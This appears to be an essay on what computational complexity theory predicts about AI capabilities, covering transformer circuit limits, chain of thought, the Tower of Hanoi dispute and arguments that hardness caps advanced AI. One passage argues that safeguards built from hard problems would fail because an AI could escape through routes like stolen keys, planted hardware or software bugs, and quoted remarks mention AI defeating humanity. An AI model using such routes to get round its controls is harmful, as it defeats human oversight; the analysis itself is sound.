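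If the refutation is correct, the sceptic's argument fails, but some forecasts based on it may still be right. For example, the prediction that no program would solve all 400 formulas in the satisfiability question can still hold, because the new algorithm may be too slow to help.

Proving an assumption makes the hardness results that rely on it firmer but does not broaden them. If the proofs of Khot's conjecture and VP ≠ VNP hold, results that relied on either one no longer need to assume it. The limits on Max-Cut still require P ≠ NP and still concern only guarantees that hold for every input. The limit on the permanent covers only methods that add and multiply.

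These results are weak evidence of how often experts are right, because the sample is small and the companies chose what to publish. Experts were wrong about the ETH and matrix multiplication, right about VP ≠ VNP, and divided on unique games. Aaronson's October list adds two more cases. OpenAI claims to have proved an assumption about memory use that nobody seriously doubted, and the claimed answer to a question about quantum computers is the opposite of what most experts expected.

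The sample probably also contains too many failed assumptions. A hardness assumption is usually easier to refute than to prove, because a single algorithm can refute it. If AI systems worked equally hard on a hundred assumptions, the false ones would probably be settled sooner on average, and the early results would make experts look less reliable than they are. By the same reasoning, each month in which AI systems look for a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability and don't find one is some evidence for P ≠ NP. Outsiders can use that evidence only if the companies report what they tried and how much computing they used.

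## Do theorems about language models predict their failures?

NP-hardness limits all algorithms equally, but researchers have also proved limits specific to transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. A forecaster might use these theorems to predict that language models will remain unable to do some tasks, however large they become. That prediction holds only if the system that eventually attempts the task still works the way the theorem assumes.

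### One pass through a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position first collects a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation of its own. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that must happen one after another is the same for ten tokens as for a million.

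Complexity theorists describe such computations as circuits, networks of simple gates. AND, OR and NOT gates operate on yes/no values, and a majority gate outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input length n grows and the number of gates is at most polynomial in n. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass.

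Their proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the model stores each number with at most a constant multiple of log n bits. This is fairly realistic, since log₂ of a million is only about 20. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer assumed unlimited precision, which no real hardware has. If precision doesn't grow with the input, one pass can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

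A constant-depth circuit can multiply two long numbers by forming all the products of single digits at once and then adding them up in a fixed number of layers. Division is also in TC0, by a proof that *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) cites, even though the school method finds one digit at a time. The theorem therefore can't explain why a model gets arithmetic wrong.

It is more relevant to long chains in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the prompt lists n swaps. Under standard conjectures, no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute where the ball ends up for every n. Nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than P. The claim that one pass can't solve satisfiability also needs an unproved assumption, though a weaker one than P ≠ NP.

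The limit may also lie far beyond any real prompt. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 2ᵏ swaps take only k rounds. If each round needed two layers, a 100-layer model could in principle follow 2⁵⁰ swaps, or about a million billion. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results are asymptotic and that transformers might easily solve small instances.

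### Writing out the steps

The one-pass theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate text before it answers, and each new token starts another pass with all the earlier tokens as input. In the cups example, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass has to follow only one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. The answer depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length n:

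| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| A multiple of log n (about 10 for n = 1,000) | Little or nothing more |
| A multiple of n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the result in the last row, they showed how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then. Simulating t steps of the machine takes t tokens.

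This construction needs more assumptions than the one-pass result. Precision must grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and intermediate text. Attention must average over only the best-matching positions, whereas real models give every position some weight. The construction also slightly changes how the network rescales its numbers. The precision assumption matters less for the general point because, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that chain of thought also lets fixed-precision transformers solve inherently serial problems. All these results concern what some setting of the model's weights could do, and training may not find that setting.

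A transformer that generates polynomially many tokens can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP-hard problems remain as hard for it as for any other program. The only remaining limit specific to transformers is the number of tokens required, which can be very large. A calculation with n³ steps, for example, would take a billion tokens for n = 1,000.

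The faster progress of reasoning models on Epoch AI's index fits this result. The theorem was not much of a forecast, though, because researchers had already seen in 2022 that writing out steps improved answers. It also gave no way to estimate the size of the gain.

### Multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of picking numbers from a list. When asked to multiply two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer.

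The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step of the working. Training long after performance had stopped improving didn't help either, and cost $50,000 for one model. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. The models had probably memorised some of these answers or guessed them from familiar patterns.

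Dziri and colleagues note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. The failures therefore came from what the models had learned, which the circuit theorems don't cover.

They offered a different theoretical argument, based on errors that build up. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and gets back from a wrong intermediate result to a right one with probability at most c. If s(n) is the chance that the result is right after n steps, then

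s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c)·s(n−1) + c

As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 1%, the chance of success on a very long task is at most 9% if c = 0.1% and at most 91% if c = 10%.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on c. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was much smaller than ε, since a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. That assumption is reasonable unless the model rereads its work and corrects it. OpenAI's Olympiad result, which its model achieved without tools, is evidence against the prediction that accumulated errors would ruin long reasoning, though it doesn't show how many digits a newer model can multiply unaided. A model that can run code doesn't have to work through the multiplication itself, because one line of code gives the exact product.

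### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a similar collapse in models trained to reason, in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. They collected 25 answers per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning model V3.

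The models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers".

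Most of the dispute that followed was about the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move n discs of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The player must move the n − 1 smaller discs to the third peg, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller discs back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n−1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1.

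*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that such lists soon exceed what a model can output. The table below gives the totals at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last two columns give the chance of a perfect list if every move has the same chance of being right.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
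|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% | 4% |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so none could have listed the moves for 15 discs, and failing at that size is not evidence about their ability to reason. Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the collapse began at seven or eight discs, where the list takes only a few thousand tokens, so output length doesn't explain the main result.

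Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short by choice, as when one wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made illegal or wrong moves early, typically around move 40 of the 255 for eight discs. For the runs they describe, their argument is stronger, because a model that only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves.

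A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, which is consistent with 99.9% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve the eight-disc puzzle about 77% of the time, but almost none of its eight-disc attempts were correct. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed within 50 with twelve. So mistakes became more frequent as the puzzle grew, even though each move was no harder to work out. The same simple rule solves the puzzle at any size: move the smallest disc on every other turn, always cycling through the pegs in the same order, and make the only other legal move in between.

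Two of the other puzzles had flaws. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with limits on who may be together. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original paper counted these cases as failures. The revised paper drops them and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs need only 11 crossings. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but the grader accepted any valid one.

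Claude could complete 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 river crossings, a difference that no theorem about transformers predicted. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles were rare in Claude's training data. They conclude that a puzzle's computational complexity is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could carry out thousands of moves themselves. Which of the two results matters for a forecast depends on whether the models may use programs.

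### Tasks that cost more than one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a much broader claim. They assume that running a language model takes about N²·d operations, where N is the length of the prompt in tokens and d is how many numbers represent each token. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of size n < N that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, the model must either give a wrong answer or reach a right one only by accident. They add that a second model can't check the first one's answer, because checking would also take too many operations.

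The proof relies on a result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns from 1965, which established that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less. That result is sound, but it doesn't show which everyday tasks are among those problems, and the paper's own examples are weaker than they appear:

- **Counting strings.** Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't work out how many strings of k tokens can be made from n tokens, because listing them takes nᵏ steps. But the number is simply nᵏ, which nobody needs a list to calculate.
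- **Multiplying matrices.** The textbook method takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain both matrices. Two 100 × 100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so N² is at least 400 million, while the multiplication takes only one million steps. Faster methods also exist.
- **Checking an answer.** Checking can be much cheaper than solving. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test whether AB = C by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, each test takes about three million steps instead of a billion, and 20 tests miss a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

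The formula is also inaccurate at practical sizes. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when a small Llama model with d = 3,072 processed a 17-token prompt. N²·d gives less than one million, because it omits constant factors and work that grows linearly with N. At 6.4 billion operations per token, a task of exactly n³ steps could exceed the model's computation in one pass only for prompts of more than 80,000 tokens.

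The most serious problem is that N²·d describes a single pass. A model that writes M tokens runs about M passes, and with enough passes a transformer can solve every problem in P, including every task that takes n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka gave two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape their limit. The first is that each pass can still do only the same limited amount of computation, but an ordinary processor is also limited at each step and completes long calculations by taking many steps. Their second reason, that many tasks need far more tokens than models have, is stronger. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the textbook method would take billions of tokens, which nobody would pay for when a computer can do the same work in well under a second.

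### The model or the system?

Forecasters usually want to know whether a system can do a task, and most systems now include more than a model. They may run code, call a SAT solver or a proof checker, store notes outside the prompt, or divide the work among several copies of a model. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one model can, and they mention systems that combine models with other software. But they also apply their theorem to agents, many of which can run programs. When an agent runs a program, the computation in one pass of the model no longer limits the total.

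The Tower of Hanoi shows how the relevant limit changes with the system:

| System | Main limit | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of a transformer | Constant depth | One token, so not even a full move |
| A model that writes out every move | Errors and output length | At most 12 discs in 64,000 tokens |
| A model that writes a program and runs it | Ordinary computing time | 15 discs in a fraction of a second |

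The last system also has limits. The Tower of Hanoi solution for 64 discs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, and listing them at a billion moves per second would take about 585 years. This forecast of failure is reliable because it follows from the length of the answer, whatever system produces it. But failures that depended on a model computing everything internally or in its own text have often disappeared when developers added tools.

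The software around a model, called a harness, can change the model's score on a test. GPT-6 Astra got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. A theorem about the model alone could not have predicted the gap, because the model was the same in both cases.

In autumn 2026, models still could not reliably confirm that their own work was correct, as retractions of AI results that lacked Lean proofs showed. This was one of the failures Sikka and Sikka had predicted, but it persisted for a different reason than the one they gave. The amount of computation required can't be the cause, because checking a fully written-out proof takes far less computation than finding it. A separate checker solved much of the problem without any change to the transformer.

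For other kinds of checking, the predicted limit applies to engineers as well as AI systems. The number of possible states of a large program grows exponentially with its number of variables, so neither can test them all. Both can still find most of the faults by running thousands of tests. A forecast that AI will "verify software" should therefore state whether it means passing a given set of tests or proving that the program never fails.

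The theorems are most useful when a task rules out tools and written steps. For example, a model might have to approve or block a payment with a single token. If the right decision depended on following thousands of linked transfers in order, the one-pass result would be a reason to doubt that a larger model with the same number of layers could make it reliably. In the satisfiability question, the language model only has to write the solver. The finished program contains no transformer, so its success on the 400 formulas doesn't depend on what a transformer can compute in one pass.

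## Does computational complexity cap what advanced AI can achieve?

Some writers think that computational complexity limits what AI can achieve, whatever kind of model people build. They argue that the computation needed to solve most useful problems grows so quickly with problem size that a far more intelligent system, or one with far more hardware, could solve only slightly larger problems. If they were right, forecasters could expect modest gains from advanced AI without studying any particular task.

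### Steeply rising costs

The technologist Ramez Naam, whose posts Gwern quotes at length, starts from computational chemistry, which uses computers to work out how molecules behave. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet many of its problems are still hard. According to Naam, even the fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a problem of size N, and others grow much faster. The table shows how far a trillion times the computing goes:

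| How the cost grows | Largest problem within reach |
|---|---|
| N² | 1,000,000 times as large |
| N³ | 10,000 times as large |
| N⁷ | 52 times as large |
| 2ᴺ | 40 units larger |

Naam applied the same reasoning to designing AI. If the effort grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure is 70% because doubling the effort multiplies the result by √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. Gwern objects that this can't literally be right, because the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself.

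In a later post, Naam presented a reader's spreadsheet in which each AI designs the next. Growth levelled off in almost every version where the difficulty of design rose faster than intelligence. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI of intelligence 1 can design one of intelligence 2, and the effort an AI can supply is its intelligence I times its hardware h. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, the next AI has intelligence 2√(hI). If difficulty doubles with every unit of intelligence, the next AI has intelligence 2 + log₂(hI).

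| Generation | Square difficulty, fixed hardware | Square difficulty, hardware doubling | Exponential difficulty, fixed hardware | Exponential difficulty, hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 32 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1,024 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

With fixed hardware, intelligence never passes 4. If the hardware doubles every generation, intelligence keeps growing, though much more slowly when difficulty is exponential. Naam acknowledged that the spreadsheet left out general improvements in hardware over time, but in this model they determine whether intelligence keeps growing.

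The model also requires a unit of intelligence, which nobody has. Adams makes this point against people who fear superintelligence, but it applies equally to Naam's calculation. He complains that people who debate superintelligence usually assume it has godlike computing powers and skip to asking whether it could seize a power grid. In his view, hard problems would limit such a system just as they limit people.

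Adams also suggests building safeguards for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages. That would work only if the AI had to solve the problem to escape. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency gets around encryption by intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapping private cables, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs, none of which requires a mathematical breakthrough. An AI system could look for similar routes. Some of the assumptions that experts used to judge how hard problems are have also been overturned since Adams's essay of April 2026.

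### Gwern's objections

Gwern breaks the general argument down into premises, which amount to the following:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger tasks than its rivals.
4. Handling slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, even when many AI systems receive them.

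He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers every one of them questionable or false.

The claim that most tasks are hard usually rests on theorems about exact answers to the worst instances of a very general problem. People seldom need exact answers to every instance of such a general problem. Sorting shows how much faster a less general algorithm can be. A program that sorts a million items only by comparing pairs needs about 20 million comparisons. If the items are people's ages, a program can instead count how many people are each age, which takes one pass through the list.

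People can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but its owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. A theorem about the original task doesn't apply to an easier one that serves the same purpose.

Whether the best agent gains only a little depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with problem size and where the agent's advantage comes from. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, and Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. If a method takes n³ steps, a millionfold gain in speed allows problems 100 times as large. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same gain allows only 20 more variables, so Naam's pessimism about hardware is justified in this case. A better method can help more than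 extra speed. If a computer can handle 40 variables with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, it could handle about 106 with one that takes 1.3ⁿ. An agent that is good at finding better methods may therefore get much further than one that only has faster machines.

Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. He writes that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better heuristics than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

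Gwern's examples of large rewards from small advantages come mainly from competition. If a shipping company's profit is 3% of its revenue, cutting costs by 1% raises that profit by about a third. In chess, he compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of the program Komodo in 2016. The standard Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time.

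Small advantages can also compound. An investor who earns 7% a year instead of 6% has about 60% more after 50 years. If a project's success is the product of ten factors, improving each by 10% makes the result 2.6 times as large. But small improvements don't always bring large returns. A delivery company gains almost nothing by shortening a route that is already within 0.09% of the best, unless its rivals compete on differences that small.

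Gwern also uses brains as an example. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem 11 times as clever as a mouse, so additional neurons already bring diminishing returns, yet humans have transformed the planet. The comparison is only suggestive, because humans also built up knowledge together over thousands of years, which neurons alone don't explain.

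AI systems could also have large effects without solving harder problems than people do. Producing a champion Go player takes more than 15 years of training and a large pool of children to choose from, whereas a company can copy a Go program to another computer. A million copies of a system with ordinary human abilities would make a difference even if no copy could solve larger problem instances than a person can.

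Gwern goes slightly too far in concluding that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AI can do. As one reader suggested, they are a rough guide to practical difficulty. Suppose that every known method fails, at the sizes people need, on 5% of problems with polynomial-time algorithms and 40% of NP-hard ones. Someone who knew only that a new problem was NP-hard should then estimate a 40% chance of failure instead of 5%. Results from solvers on real instances should soon outweigh that estimate, as AlphaFold's did for protein structure, which Naam had used as an example of a hard problem.

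### A claimed proof about human-like AI

Naam and Adams reason informally from theorems about other problems. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a theorem about AI itself, that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, which here means NP-hard.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future. A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might display in situation s. The engineer draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

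Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess would. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If 10 of the 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

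Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance to show that even this is intractable. Each sample in the problem pairs a string x with a single bit y. The problem guarantees that either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide from the samples which is true.

This sounds easy, but there are far too many short programs to test them all. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of the problem from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. They then suppose that a fast learning method M for human-like AI exists, and use it as follows:

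1. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
2. Test the program that M produces on new samples. With 100,000 of them, a success rate of 51% is easy to distinguish from 50%.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If it does noticeably better than chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

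This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, that is impossible, so M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They extend this claim to capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because engineers who could build the pieces and join them efficiently would have solved the whole problem efficiently.

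Even if the proof were sound, it would matter little for most forecasts of specific capabilities, because its standard is how closely a system resembles people. A chess program can win by playing moves no human would consider, even though it wouldn't meet that standard.

### What the data look like

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the first step of the reduction. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. So a method might fail completely on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and still be able to learn human behaviour.

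The proof works if M must learn from every such distribution, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which researchers have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

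Language models raise the same difficulty for the theorem. If the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next token, a model with a loss of 2 gives the token a person actually wrote a typical probability of about 14%, while random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give it 0.002%. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may succeed in very simple situations and say that rigorous tests reveal the differences between AI systems and people. But their formal standard requires only a result slightly better than chance, so such differences don't show that a system fails to meet it.

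They do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, but their paper offers a possible defence. It describes human thought as open-ended and notes that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If human behaviour includes the results of arbitrary programs, learning it might be as hard as learning anything.

Guerzhoy anticipates this defence and replies that people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and learning is easier if the data include those steps. People may also mostly carry out known procedures, for which code already exists. Some behaviour is impossible to learn, such as the messages someone produces with a secret random key, but failing to predict those messages is not interesting evidence about intelligence.

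The low standard makes this kind of repair even harder. If 1% of human behaviour were unpredictable in this way and the other 99% were easy to learn, a system could still do far better than chance overall. To repair the theorem, someone would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is hard to learn.

The dispute is therefore about whether human behaviour has enough structure for some practical method to learn it. Guerzhoy thinks it is highly structured, because people follow the rules of chess when they play it and produce mostly grammatical sentences, but he doesn't prove that a machine can learn all of it. Both sides agree that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. A forecaster who gives it a 60% chance by some date doesn't need such a proof, and the theorem is no reason to change that estimate.

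### No free lunch

Some people also cite the no-free-lunch theorems to claim that general learning is impossible. These theorems show that no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner has seen the answers for seven. Two rules fit those answers, one that assigns yes to the last string and one that assigns no. If both are equally likely, every method of guessing the last answer is right half the time.

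The result depends on treating all rules as equally likely, and almost all rules have no pattern. For strings of 20 bits there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them can be described in 1,000 bits or fewer. The outputs of a rule picked at random are therefore almost certain to be as unpredictable as coin tosses. But the world has patterns. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and objects that fell yesterday fall today.

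A learning method does well when its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the data. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. He accepts that researchers may never find a suitable bias for human-level AI, but no theorem rules out finding one. The no-free-lunch theorems give a reason to doubt that a method will do equally well on very different data, so forecasters should test its performance on such data directly.

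### Chaos and long-range prediction

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible because no model can capture systems as complex as human beings. They add that people act in open-ended environments that are non-ergodic, which roughly means that even long observation of the past doesn't reveal the range of what may happen. They dismiss rising benchmark scores because some tests are flawed and some questions leak into training data. Those faults can inflate a score, but they can't explain a machine-checked proof that solves a previously unsolved problem. People also cope with open-ended environments without an exact model of them, so competence doesn't seem to require one.

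There is a more precise limit on what anyone can predict. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts have examined chaos as a limit on AI. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If the error in measuring its present state is E₀, the error after time t is about

E(t) = E₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance E, which happens at t = ln(E/E₀)/λ. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides E₀ by 1,000 and adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the useful forecasting time.

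| Gain in precision | Added forecasting time | If errors double every two days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3/λ | 7 days |
| 1,000 times | 6.9/λ | 20 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8/λ | 40 days |

This limit comes from information missing from the measurements, not from computational hardness, so neither faster computers nor a proof that P = NP would remove it.

Suppose, for example, that each bounce in pinball multiplies the error in an AI system's estimate of the ball's position by five, and that the initial estimate is accurate to within the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the error is about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the width of the ball. Making the initial estimate a thousand times more precise would delay this by about four bounces.

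Chaos therefore limits detailed long-range forecasts, but not forecasts of averages. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon two years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

It may also be possible to control a system whose long-term behavior can't be predicted. A good pinball player can't foresee a dozen bounces but can use the flippers to correct the ball's path each time it comes back. If errors double every second and a controller measures and corrects them ten times a second, they grow by only about 7% between corrections. Gwern cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. But control requires suitable sensors and machinery, and nobody has any powerful enough to steer the weather.

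Engineers often avoid the problem by choosing systems that behave predictably. Digital circuits restore every signal to a clear 0 or 1 before a small error can grow, so a computer can run a SAT solver for billions of steps and get the same result each time. An AI system could do something similar, for example by designing a factory whose machines rarely interact in ways that amplify small faults.

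The wording of a capability forecast can decide whether chaos matters. An AI system that predicts a city's noon temperature a year ahead is unlikely to do much better than the seasonal average, however intelligent it is. One that keeps a building at 20 degrees throughout that year doesn't need a year-ahead prediction, because it can measure the temperature every minute and adjust the heating.
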